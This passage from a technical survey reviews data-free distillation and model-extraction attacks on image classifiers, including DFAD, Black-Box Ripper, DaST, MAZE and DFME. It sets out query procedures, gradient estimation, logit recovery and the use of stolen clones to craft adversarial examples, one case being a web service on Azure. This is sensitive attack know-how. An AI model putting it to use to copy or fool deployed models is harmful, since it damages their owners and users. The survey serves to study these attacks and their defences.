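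On CIFAR-10, DFAD's student reached 93.3% accuracy, close to the 93.9% of a student distilled on the real images. Micaelli and Storkey's student reached only 83.69%, but DFAD's was a much larger ResNet-18. Do and colleagues list 93.32% for Micaelli and Storkey's method with the same pair of architectures as DFAD. DFAD's student was further behind on CIFAR-100, with 67.7% against 73.3% for distillation on real images. On Caltech101, where DAFL had failed, DFAD's student reached 73.5% against 77.5% with real images.

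On the street scenes, the score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. DFAD's student scored 0.535, the same as a student distilled on real images, while DAFL's scored 0.010. DFAD's generator had learned to place traffic lights on poles. When Fang and colleagues froze the finished generator and trained a new student on its images, the student scored 0.460. The final generator's images therefore contain much of what a student needs, but the changing images during training also helped.

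### Two worries about the generator

Nothing in the game requires the generator to make realistic images, and Micaelli and Storkey consider two ways in which this could go wrong.

The generator might produce inputs far from any real image, where the teacher's outputs may have no bearing on the task. Micaelli and Storkey reply that those outputs can still be informative, since a simple student trained on random noise reached 90% accuracy on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they argue instead that the teacher is so predictable far from real images that the generator can hardly find inputs there on which the student disagrees with it. Several networks classified uniform noise mostly as birds or frogs, which suggests that there are few decision boundaries in those regions.

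The reply about MNIST does not extend to harder tasks, since noise gives only chance-level results on CIFAR-10. The reply about CIFAR-10 is more convincing, but uniform noise is only one kind of unrealistic image. Micaelli and Storkey say their generator makes coarse textures early in training and later mostly fine patterns that mean little to people. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) gives the reply some support. It describes a drift away from the training distribution when the teacher has deliberately been made useless outside one domain, and says ordinary teachers do not cause this drift.

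Binici, Pham and colleagues (2021) report less reassuring results in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data*. They ran DFAD on Fashion-MNIST, and after many attempts the student reached only 70.0% accuracy, against 90.4% for DAFL. They attribute this to the lack of any constraint keeping the synthetic images realistic, which can produce a student that imitates the teacher on the wrong kind of image. They also found the results very sensitive to training settings, whereas Micaelli and Storkey could halve or double most of their own settings without effect.

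Micaelli and Storkey also worry that the generator might produce only adversarial examples, near-identical images with different labels, and they observed that it does produce some. In response, they cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels look wrong to people, but a new classifier trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set when the classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each original class was always changed to the same other class. Adversarial changes can therefore contain patterns that help classify real images, although people do not notice them.

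Micaelli and Storkey's conclusion that such patterns hold most of the knowledge needed for the task is too strong, since a classifier trained on the normal images reached 95.3%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns are of little use to models that learn without labels, but this hardly affects distillation, because the student learns from a teacher's labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) is more relevant because it distinguishes adversarial examples that use these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. A student that learned such blind spots would probably gain fidelity to the teacher without becoming more accurate.

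A further experiment by Micaelli and Storkey suggests that their student copies the teacher's boundaries closely. They took real test images that both networks classified alike and altered them step by step until the student assigned them to another class, comparing the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the new class as they went. The average gap was 0.09 on SVHN and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a student distilled on real images. Such a close match would help an attacker who wants a clone for reconnaissance.

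### Disagreement and confidence together

Binici and colleagues combined the rules by adding DAFL's three losses to a disagreement loss. The student's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose to 92.3%, higher than with DAFL or DFAD. Patel, Mopuri and Qiu later reran all three methods with the same generator architecture in *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (2023). The table gives the student's highest accuracy during training.

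| Dataset | Classes | Teacher | Confidence (DAFL) | Disagreement (DFAD) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 97.45% | 94.23% | 94.68% | 95.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.72% | 92.23% | 93.21% | 93.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77.94% | 73.78% | 69.73% | 76.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 60.83% | 35.46% | 19.60% | 45.61% |

With ten classes, the three methods are within two points of one another. With 100 or 200 classes, disagreement alone is clearly the worst and the combination is clearly the best. Micaelli and Storkey's finding that a confidence term hurts performance may therefore apply only to tasks with few classes, the only kind they tested. The combined method also measures disagreement differently from DFAD, but this probably matters little, since Binici and colleagues found differences of only 0.2 points between measures.

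The number of classes may matter, Do and colleagues suggest, because each added class gives the generator another way to produce disagreement. If the teacher assigns an image to one of 1,000 classes with high confidence, the student can disagree strongly by predicting any of the other 999, and the generator may switch between these solutions at each update. Do and colleagues therefore give the generator a class along with the noise and reward it when the teacher assigns the image to that class. This brings back a confidence criterion, with the classes balanced in advance.

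### Forgetting

Binici and colleagues also pointed out that the game itself can make the student forget what it learned from earlier images, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Once the student has learned the images on which it disagreed most with the teacher, the generator moves on to different ones, and the student then trains only on those. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, the student had forgotten one class by the third round.

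Binici, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay*, give an example on CIFAR-10 in which the accuracy of DFAD's student peaked in the eighth of 100 epochs and then declined. Someone without real images cannot measure accuracy and so would not know when to stop. Fang and colleagues had reported the highest accuracy from each run, which hides this decline. DFAD's student averaged 86.1% accuracy over all epochs on CIFAR-10, with a peak of 93.3%, and 63.5% on MNIST, with a peak of 98.3%.

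These averages include the early epochs, when any student still performs poorly. Patel and colleagues found that DFAD's student averaged 92.85% on CIFAR-10 over the last fifth of training, close to its peak of 93.21%. How much a student forgets therefore seems to depend on the training settings.

Most remedies show the student old images again:

- **Memory bank.** Binici and colleagues' 2021 method stores up to ten batches of old images and mixes some of them with the new ones. On Fashion-MNIST this raised the student's accuracy from 92.3% to 92.9%.
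- **A second generator.** Their 2022 method trains another network to reproduce the old images, which takes 2.1 MB of memory, whereas a method that stored every image used 250 MB on CIFAR-10. At first the teacher's average confidence in the reproduced images was only 14%, because small errors in the pixels changed their class. Comparing the teacher's internal features for the original and reproduced images, as well as the pixels, solved this.
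- **A slower copy of the generator.** Do and colleagues keep a copy whose weights are a moving average of the generator's past weights, and train the student on images from both.

Do and colleagues compared their remedy, a slower copy of the generator, with the memory bank and with no remedy. On ImageNet, the student's accuracy was 41.23% with no remedy, 43.30% with the memory bank and 45.48% with the slower copy. On CIFAR-100, it was 62.59% with no remedy, 61.25% with the memory bank and 64.05% with the slower copy. Do and colleagues attribute the memory bank's failure to a cut in the student's learning rate, after which the student could not adapt to the stored images again. Using the slower copy increased training time by about 40%. The student still needed images from the current generator, because it soon stopped improving when trained only on the slower copy's images.

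Adding the losses on old and new images can pull the student's weights in opposite directions. Patel and colleagues therefore take a trial step on the new images and then measure the loss on the old ones, which favours updates that help with both. With a memory bank on CIFAR-100, this raised the student's peak accuracy from 76.14% to 77.11%. The instability remains, however. Lyu and colleagues still use the min-max game in 2026, and try to steady the generator with an extra task in which a network restores missing parts of the generated images.

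An attacker could store the victim's replies and reuse old images without paying for the same queries again. Producing new images is harder without the teacher's gradient, which Fang and colleagues call indispensable early in training, when the untrained student provides no useful guidance.

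## 2020: The first black-box attacks, by search and by substitution

The confidence and disagreement rules both use the victim's gradients to train the generator, but a black-box victim does not provide them. Two attacks published in 2020 worked without them. One used trial and error to find images that the victim classified with confidence, and the other used the clone's gradients in place of the victim's.

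### The missing gradient

Suppose a generator with weights $\theta$ turns noise into an image $x$, and its loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the victim's output $V(x)$ and the clone's output $C(x)$. By the chain rule, the gradient that trains the generator is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V}\,\underbrace{\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}}_{\text{missing}} \;+\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C}\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial x} \right)\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

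The attacker chooses the loss and owns both the clone and the generator, so they can compute every factor in the generator's gradient except $\partial V/\partial x$, the victim's Jacobian. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Jacobian has 30,720 entries, one for each combination of the ten outputs and 3,072 pixel values. *MAZE* (2020) notes that computing them by backpropagation requires the victim's parameters, and describes an attack that instead estimates the gradient from extra queries.

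The lack of gradients through the victim affects only the generator's training, and it hurts the confidence rule more than the disagreement rule. DAFL's losses depend only on the victim's output, so the attacker can't compute their gradients. A disagreement loss also depends on the clone's output, and the attacker can still compute that part of its gradient.

### Black-Box Ripper: searching for confident images

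Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, first train an image generator on proxy data, real pictures that may have nothing to do with the victim's task, and then freeze it. After that they change only the noise vector $z$ that goes into the generator. They pick a class at random and look for a $z$ whose image the victim assigns to that class. The measure of success, called the fitness function, is the squared distance between the victim's probabilities and the ideal answer:

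$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( V_i(G(z)) - y_i \big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, so a lower value is better. The search is evolutionary:

1. Draw 30 noise vectors at random, with every coordinate between −3 and 3.
2. Turn them into images, query the victim and compute $F$ for each.
3. Stop if the lowest value is below 0.02, or if step 4 has already run ten times, and keep the best image.
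4. Otherwise keep the ten best vectors, make 20 copies of vectors picked at random from those ten, add Gaussian noise to the copies, and return to step 2.

If a three-class victim scores an image (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), the image's fitness for the first class is 0.17 and the search continues. At (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the fitness is 0.015, which is below the threshold of 0.02, so the search stops. With ten classes, that threshold corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.87 to 0.90 for the chosen class, depending on how the victim distributes the remaining probability.

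This method applies the confidence rule without gradients. Choosing the classes at random serves the same purpose as the class-balance loss, and the frozen generator keeps the images fairly natural. The clone has no role in choosing the images and is trained only on the victim's probabilities for the finished ones, with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Bărbălău and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 victim with 82.5% accuracy. They took proxy data from the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10, and repeated the test with fewer and fewer of those classes. The table compares their clones with those of KnockoffNets, which queries the victim with the proxy images themselves, and with students of DeGAN, a white-box distillation method that trains a generator on proxy data using the teacher's gradients.

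| Method | 90 proxy classes | 40 | 10 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnockoffNets | 74.5% | 65.7% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| DeGAN (white-box) | 80.5% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 59.5% |
| Black-Box Ripper | 79.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% | 69.9% |

The search beats KnockoffNets by less than five points with 90 classes and by more than 33 with six. It also beats the white-box method in three of the four columns, which is surprising because the attack has much less information. The rise from 76.5% to 77.9% as the proxy data shrinks is probably due to Bărbălău and colleagues using a different type of generator for the two smallest sets.

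Some of the gain over KnockoffNets may come from the generator, which can produce unlimited new images, rather than from the search. Experiments on other victims separate the two effects, and show that the search helped most where random images did worst. One victim recognised ten species of monkey with 77.4% accuracy, and the generator had been trained on photographs of celebrities. Clones reached 54.7% when trained on the photographs themselves, 57.3% on random images from the generator and 69.4% on images from the search. With a generator of cats and dogs, the search raised accuracy from 65.0% to 71.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, with CIFAR-10 as proxy data, it raised accuracy only from 87.6% to 90.0%.

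The images the search finds may not look like the chosen class. One search for a common squirrel monkey ended with a cat among leaves and branches, which the victim model classified as a squirrel monkey with 99.37% probability. Another, for a bald uakari, a monkey with a red face, turned a dog's snout into a red stain and reached a probability of 99.98%. Bărbălău and colleagues connect this with evidence that convolutional networks recognise objects mostly by texture.

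*Black-Box Ripper* states that the number of queries is not an issue in its setting. If the attacker keeps the scores of the ten surviving vectors, a single search takes up to 230 queries, with 30 at the start and 20 in each of ten further rounds. Each search produces one training image, so a batch of 64 could take 14,720 queries. KnockoffNets uses one query per image. In the comparison, KnockoffNets had as many queries as it needed for the clone to stop improving, but the random images from the generator had no matching query budget, so part of the search's advantage over them comes from its extra queries. Ionescu and Hondru (2023), in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, revisited the question with small, equal budgets. Under those budgets, their method generally outperformed *Black-Box Ripper*, which Ionescu had co-written.

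The search also depends on soft labels. If the victim returns only the top label, $F$ is 0 when the label matches the chosen class and 2 when it does not, so the attacker cannot tell which of 30 wrong images is closest. Bărbălău and colleagues therefore suggest that services limit access to confidence scores.

### DaST: the clone in the victim's place

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) kept the trainable generator and trained both networks without real images. Like Papernot and colleagues, Zhou, Wu and colleagues wanted a clone for crafting adversarial examples that would transfer to the victim, so the clone did not have to be accurate.

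Zhou and colleagues start from the disagreement game, played over a distance $d$ between the outputs of victim and clone. For soft labels, $d$ is the length of the difference between the two probability vectors. For hard labels, it is the cross-entropy between the victim's label and the clone's output. The generator minimises $e^{-d}$, which equals 1 when the two models agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The exponential scales the gradient of $d$ by $e^{-d}$, so large disagreements influence the generator less, much as the logarithm does in DFAD. They chose the exponential to keep training stable.

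They feared that without further constraints the generator would produce only a small range of images from a few classes. They therefore gave it one branch per class. To make an image of class $n$, the noise passes through the $n$-th branch, a stack of layers that enlarges it step by step, and then through a final network that all the branches share. A label-control loss is meant to ensure that the image really belongs to class $n$:

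$$\mathcal{L}_{lc} = H\big(n, V(G(z,n))\big) = -\log V_n(G(z,n))$$

This is a confidence loss with the classes fixed in advance, and training a generator on it requires the victim's gradient. At this point Zhou and colleagues replace $V$ with $C$. They argue that the clone's outputs gradually approach the victim's during training, so the clone can stand in for it. The generator's full loss is then

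$$\mathcal{L}_G = e^{-d(V,\,C)} + 0.2 \times \big(-\log C_n(G(z,n))\big)$$

The first term rewards disagreement and the second rewards confidence, but the confidence is now the clone's. Three images made for the first of three classes show the effect, with soft labels:

| Victim's output | Clone's output | $e^{-d}$ | Label-control term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
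| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

The image on which both models agree has the highest loss, so disagreement affects the loss more than confidence does. Of the two images with equal disagreement, the one that the clone classifies confidently and the victim does not has the lower loss. DAFL's one-hot loss, computed on the victim, would rank those two in the opposite order.

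The first term still contains the victim's output, and its exact gradient still needs the victim's Jacobian. Hong, Huang and Chen (2022), in *MEGA*, explain that DaST treats the victim's output as a constant. In the chain rule, this sets $\partial V/\partial x$ to zero and keeps the clone's part. Write $J_V$ and $J_C$ for the two Jacobians. For half the squared distance, whose gradient has the same direction as that of the distance itself, the exact gradient and the one DaST follows are

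$$\text{exact: } (J_V - J_C)^{\top}(V - C) \qquad\qquad \text{DaST: } -J_C^{\top}(V - C)$$

DaST's approximate gradient is close to the exact one if small changes to the image barely affect the victim's output. But if the clone responds to every pixel as the victim does and its outputs are still slightly off, the exact gradient is zero, because any small change to the image changes both outputs by the same amount. DaST's gradient is not zero, so the generator keeps altering the image without increasing the disagreement. The approximation can therefore become more misleading as the clone improves.

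The opposite holds for the label-control term. An untrained clone's confidence in class $n$ is unrelated to the victim's, but a good clone's confidence predicts it fairly well. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu) likewise uses the clone as a proxy for the victim that becomes useful as training proceeds. But a generator can learn to exploit the clone's mistakes. *IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) trains its generator entirely through the clone and limits the number of generator updates to avoid this.

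The clone also cannot replace the victim in the disagreement term, because its distance from itself is always zero. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues later trained a second clone to take the victim's place in that term (*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, 2023).

### What the DaST clones could do

On MNIST, the clone reached 97.82% accuracy with soft labels and 83.95% with hard labels. Zhou and colleagues then used it to alter test images with several standard methods. The most successful was usually the basic iterative method (BIM), which changes the pixels in many small steps in the direction that raises the clone's error. The victim misclassified 96.36% of the BIM examples made with the soft-label clone and 64.61% of those made with the hard-label clone. The rate was 85.70% for examples made with a network trained on the victim's own 60,000 training images, lower than for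 the soft-label clone, which was trained without any real digit images.

On CIFAR-10, the clone was too inaccurate to replace the victim, but its adversarial examples often transferred. It classified only 25.15% of test images correctly with soft labels and 20.35% with hard labels, where guessing gives 10%. Yet 59.71% of the soft-label clone's BIM examples fooled the victim, about the same as for a network trained on the real data (59.18%). The transfer rate depended heavily on the clone's architecture. It was 31.70% for a ResNet-18 clone and 93.13% for a VGG-13 clone, perhaps because the victim was also a VGG network (VGG-16).

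Zhou and colleagues also attacked the example digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, which they deployed on Azure as a web service without knowing its architecture or learning method. With hard labels, the clone reached 90.75% accuracy, close to the victim's 91.93%, and the victim misclassified 98.35% of the BIM examples made with the clone. With soft labels, the clone's accuracy was only 79.35% and the victim misclassified 96.42% of the examples, a weaker result that Zhou and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The test shows that the attack works over a real web interface, but it is weak evidence about commercial models, because the victim was a teaching example that Zhou and colleagues call too simple.

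DaST's hard-label attack on Azure took 20 million queries. The Boundary attack, a rival method, needs no clone and instead queries the victim directly as it alters each image. It fooled the same service every time with alterations of similar size, using an average of about 670 queries per image. At that rate, DaST saves queries only for someone who wants more than about 30,000 adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues reply that DaST's queries are harder to trace because each one is a different image, while the Boundary attack sends several hundred versions of the same image.

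### Later tests of DaST

Hong and colleagues could not reproduce DaST's reported accuracy on MNIST. In their tests, the clone reached 66.11% with soft labels and 68.69% with hard labels, and only 29.74% and 33.07% on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy fluctuated throughout training. They report that DaST saves the clone at every iteration and picks the most accurate one at the end, which an attacker without real test images cannot do. This selection could explain part of the gap between their figures and the original ones.

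Zhang and colleagues found far lower accuracy still, between 16% and 24% on MNIST and about 15% on CIFAR-10. But they allowed only hard labels and, on MNIST, 25,000 queries, one eight-hundredth of the number Zhou and colleagues used on Azure. These results are evidence that DaST needs many queries, not that the original results were wrong.

*DST* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) reports a third set of tests on adversarial examples. The table gives the share of untargeted BIM examples that the victim misclassified, counting any wrong label as a success, when the clone had learned from soft labels.

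| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.36% | 81.52% | 27.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.71% | 53.92% | 58.54% |

The three groups' results roughly agree on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. The size of the clone is unlikely to be the reason, since Hong and colleagues used one with three convolutional layers, and a three-layer clone in the original paper had a success rate of 94.86%. Hong and colleagues' victim was not unusually hard to fool either, since a clone trained on real digits succeeded 79.02% of the time. Both later groups were promoting their own methods and had little reason to get the best out of DaST, though Wang and colleagues still found it about level with MAZE. Victims and permitted alterations also differ between the papers. In their survey *Back in Black*, which classes DaST as a transfer attack, Mahmood and Rathbun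 (2021) warn that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the attacks meet the same conditions.

Untargeted success is also a lenient standard. When Hong and colleagues required the CIFAR-10 victim to return one particular wrong class, the success rate of DaST's BIM examples fell from 58.54% to 0.27%, and their own method did no better. Zhou and colleagues had reported 20.22% for targeted attacks on the same dataset.

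## 2020–2021: Estimating the victim's gradient with extra queries

An attacker who cannot compute the victim's gradient can estimate it by changing an input slightly and querying the victim again. If making a pixel slightly brighter raises the victim's probability for "cat", the derivative for that pixel is positive, and the size of the change gives an estimate of its value. In 2020, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi used such estimates to train a generator in *MAZE*, and later that year Truong and colleagues did the same in DFME (data-free model extraction).

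MAZE and DFME keep the adversarial training used in distillation, where a generator seeks inputs on which the student and the victim disagree, and the student learns to match the victim. DaST had also trained this way, but it left out the part of the generator's gradient that passes through the victim. MAZE and DFME estimate that part using extra queries.

### Measuring a gradient

Zeroth-order gradient estimation approximates a gradient from a function's outputs alone. MAZE and DFME use a version called forward differences. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the generator's loss for an image $x$ made of $d$ numbers. The attacker draws $m$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$, each a vector of length 1, moves the image a small distance $\epsilon$ along each of them, and computes

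$$\hat\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\, u_i$$

The fraction is the slope of the loss along $u_i$, and multiplying it by $u_i$ converts it into a change to the image. The factor $d$ corrects the scale, because the estimate from a single random direction would otherwise average only $1/d$ of the gradient. Both attacks use $\epsilon = 0.001$.

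If the loss on a two-pixel image rises by 1 per unit of the first pixel and by 2 per unit of the second, the true gradient is $(1, 2)$. A step along the first pixel gives a slope of 1 and an estimate of $2 \times 1 \times (1, 0) = (2, 0)$. A step along the second gives a slope of 2 and an estimate of $2 \times 2 \times (0, 1) = (0, 4)$. Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient.

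A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and testing each one would take 3,072 extra queries per image. The attacks test far fewer directions, which gives a poor estimate. With ten random directions, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{10/3072} \approx 0.06$, and with one direction it is about 0.02. A perfect estimate would score 1 and a useless one 0, so these estimates are weak but still point slightly towards the true gradient.

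Updating the generator requires the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights. Kariyappa and colleagues found it impractical to estimate this gradient directly because the generator has millions of weights. But the chain rule splits it into the gradient for the image, $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x$, and a second factor, $\partial x/\partial \theta$, which the attacker can compute exactly. Only the image gradient needs queries, and it has 3,072 entries. By the same rough calculation as before, estimating the gradient for a million weights directly would take more than 3,000 directions to be as accurate as ten directions at the image.

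Both attacks estimate the first factor as a whole. It includes the clone's share of the gradient, which the attacker could have computed exactly.

### A round of MAZE

MAZE uses the KL divergence between the victim's and the clone's probabilities as the loss for both networks. The generator maximises it and the clone minimises it. The attack repeats three steps until it has used up its query budget:

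1. Generate 128 images, query the victim on each one and on ten slightly altered copies of it, estimate the gradients and update the generator once.
2. Generate 128 new images, query the victim on them, update the clone and store the images with the victim's replies. Do this five times.
3. Draw stored images and replies at random and update the clone on them, ten times over.

For a batch of $B$ images, $N_G$ generator updates and $N_C$ clone updates, the number of queries per round is

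$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big) = 128 \times (11 + 5) = 2{,}048$$

The generator accounts for $128 \times 11 = 1{,}408$ of these, or 69%, and the clone for the other 640. A budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 rounds, during which the clone sees about 9.4 million different images. The attacker uses the remaining 20.6 million queries to train the generator that makes those images.

The third step, experience replay, requires no queries and counters forgetting, which was also a problem in distillation. Kariyappa and colleagues add that replay keeps the generator from making redundant images similar to its earlier ones, because the clone still classifies those correctly. Replay raised the clone's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

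### What MAZE achieved

Kariyappa and colleagues attacked four classifiers, including one for GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs. They allowed 5 million queries for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN and 30 million for GTSRB and CIFAR-10. They compared their attack with KnockoffNets using a surrogate dataset, Papernot and colleagues' augmentation method using 100 seed images from the victim's training data, and an attack using random patterns.

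| Dataset | Victim | MAZE | MAZE, normalised | KnockoffNets | Seed images | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.04% | 81.90% | 0.90 | 47.26% | 62.65% | 62.91% |
| SVHN | 95.25% | 93.85% | 0.99 | 92.77% | 17.16% | 51.86% |
| GTSRB | 97.43% | 88.31% | 0.91 | 89.86% | 12.80% | 38.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 89.85% | 0.97 | 82.56% | 25.11% | 10.17% |

MAZE used no real images and produced the best clone in three of four cases. Its CIFAR-10 result stands out because querying with random patterns produced a clone with chance-level accuracy, and DaST's clones had reached only about 25%.

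MAZE's advantage over KnockoffNets is less secure. KnockoffNets' surrogate dataset for Fashion-MNIST was MNIST, whose digits look nothing like clothes. For CIFAR-10 it was CIFAR-100, a good match, and the clone reached 0.89 of the victim's accuracy. Truong and colleagues' clone, trained on 50,000 images from the same surrogate dataset, reached 0.98, slightly more than MAZE. An attacker is therefore better off with MAZE only when they have no suitable photographs.

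To measure how much the poor gradient estimates reduced the clones' accuracy, Kariyappa and colleagues repeated the attack with true gradients, treating the victim as a white box for this test only. They reduced the query budgets to between 1.25 million and 20 million, depending on the dataset, so that any difference would show. The clones trained with estimated gradients were on average 3.8% less accurate, but the difference was negligible at 30 million queries.

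### A hundred real images

An attacker may have a few examples of the victim's data. Kariyappa and colleagues developed a partial-data variant, MAZE-PD, for this case and tested it with 100 training images per victim. It adds a third network, a critic, which learns to give real images higher scores than synthetic ones. The generator's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathrm{KL}\big(V(x) \,\|\, C(x)\big) - \lambda D(x)$$

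where $D(x)$ is the critic's score and $\lambda = 10$. The generator now has to find images that look real as well as images on which victim and clone disagree. A penalty on the critic's gradient stops its scores from changing too abruptly between similar images. Training the critic takes no queries, since it never uses the victim's output.

The clones reached 0.97 to 1.0 of the victim's accuracy on all four datasets and needed fewer queries. The table gives the query budget at which each attack reached a normalised accuracy of 0.90.

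| Dataset | MAZE | MAZE-PD |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | more than 30 million | 2.5 million |
| SVHN | 1.25 million | 0.675 million |
| GTSRB | 30 million | 1.25 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million |

MAZE's images have no clear foreground or background, while MAZE-PD's look roughly like garments, traffic signs, cars and the number 888. Making the images more realistic evidently makes each query more useful. The same 100 images helped Papernot and colleagues' method little, and its clones stayed below 0.30 on three of the four datasets. That method can only make altered copies of its seed images, which remain close to the originals.

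### DFME and the fading KL gradient

Truong and colleagues developed the same idea concurrently. They also alternated one generator update with five clone updates, but used a batch of 256 images and a single random direction, so each round uses $256 \times (2 + 5) = 1{,}792$ queries. Of these, 71% train the clone, compared with 31% in MAZE. A service may accept only pixel values within a fixed range, and a small step can push an image's pixels outside that range. Their generator therefore ends with a function that squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, and they take the step just before that function so that each query remains valid.

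On CIFAR-10, where the victim's accuracy was 95.5%, the clone reached 88.1% with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million. On SVHN it reached 95.2% with 2 million, against the victim's 96.2%. Fang and colleagues' white-box method had reached 93.3% on CIFAR-10 with full access to the teacher, so doing without the victim's gradients lowered accuracy by roughly five points at 20 million queries.

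Truong and colleagues consider the choice of loss critical to this result. The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(V \,\|\, C)$ with respect to the clone's logit for class $i$ is $C_i - V_i$. Suppose the victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.80. If an untrained clone with three classes gives it 0.33, the derivative has a size of 0.47. Once the clone gives it 0.79, the size is 0.01. The derivative therefore shrinks as the clone improves, which is also when useful images are hardest to find.

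DFME uses the $\ell_1$ loss on the logits instead, which Fang and colleagues had already preferred to the KL divergence for the same reason. With $v_i$ and $c_i$ for the logits of victim and clone, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\ell_1}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |v_i - c_i|$$

Its derivative with respect to each of the clone's logits is 1 or −1, however small the remaining difference.

The generator, however, learns from the gradient at the image. Write $V_i = C_i(1 + \delta_i)$, so that $\delta_i$ is the relative error in the clone's probability and is near zero for a good clone. In the example it is $0.80/0.79 - 1 \approx 0.013$. The two gradients are then

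$$\nabla_x \mathrm{KL} \approx \sum_i \delta_i \left(\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial C_i}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\ell_1} = \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(v_i - c_i)\left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

Every term in the KL gradient is multiplied by the small factor $\delta_i$, whereas in the $\ell_1$ gradient the factor is 1 or −1. But both gradients also contain the difference between the two models' responses to a change in the image, which can shrink as the clone improves. The $\ell_1$ gradient can therefore shrink too, and Truong and colleagues concede that they cannot rigorously prove their hypothesis without further assumptions. Their measurements are consistent with it. As the clone's accuracy approached the victim's, the KL gradient with respect to the image shrank considerably, while the $\ell_1$ gradient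 shrank more slowly and by less.

With DFME, the clone reached 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using the KL divergence and 88.1% using the $\ell_1$ loss. On SVHN, it reached 84.7% and 95.2%, respectively.

Fading gradients may only partly explain the gain from the $\ell_1$ loss. DFME trains its generator with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which should offset a general decline. The relative contribution of each image to the batch's gradient may matter more. An image on which the models nearly agree contributes almost nothing under the KL divergence but still contributes under the $\ell_1$ loss. Some of the gain may also come from the clone, which trains on the same loss. Sanyal and colleagues tried both losses for distillation in a soft-label version of their attack and gained 3% with the $\ell_1$ loss on synthetic images.

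### Recovering the logits

The $\ell_1$ loss needs the victim's logits, and a service returns probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is the logit plus a constant that is the same for every class but differs from image to image:

$$\log V_i(x) = v_i(x) + b(x), \qquad b(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j(x)}$$

Truong and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the mean log-probability:

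$$v_i^* = \log V_i - \overline{\log V} = (v_i + b) - (\bar v + b) = v_i - \bar v$$

Here a bar marks the average over the $K$ classes for one image.

For probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the logarithms are about (−0.36, −1.61, −2.30) and their mean is about −1.42. Subtracting the mean from each logarithm gives logits of about (1.07, −0.19, −0.88), and applying the softmax to these returns the original probabilities.

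The recovered values equal the true logits if the true logits average zero. In three trained networks of different architectures, Truong and colleagues found averages within 0.00002 of zero, while the logits were of the order of 1. Training probably keeps the average near zero. The softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so the training loss doesn't push their average away from zero, and the usual penalty on large weights pulls it back. An attacker would lose little even if the average were not zero, since a clone with all its logits shifted equally gives the same probabilities.

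Leaving out the correction does more harm. Raw log-probabilities differed from the true logits by 3.9 to 5.0 on average, and a clone trained on them also has to learn how $b(x)$ varies from image to image. Without the correction, the clone's accuracy was about 15 points lower on CIFAR-10, at 73.2%, but less than a point lower on SVHN, at 94.4%.

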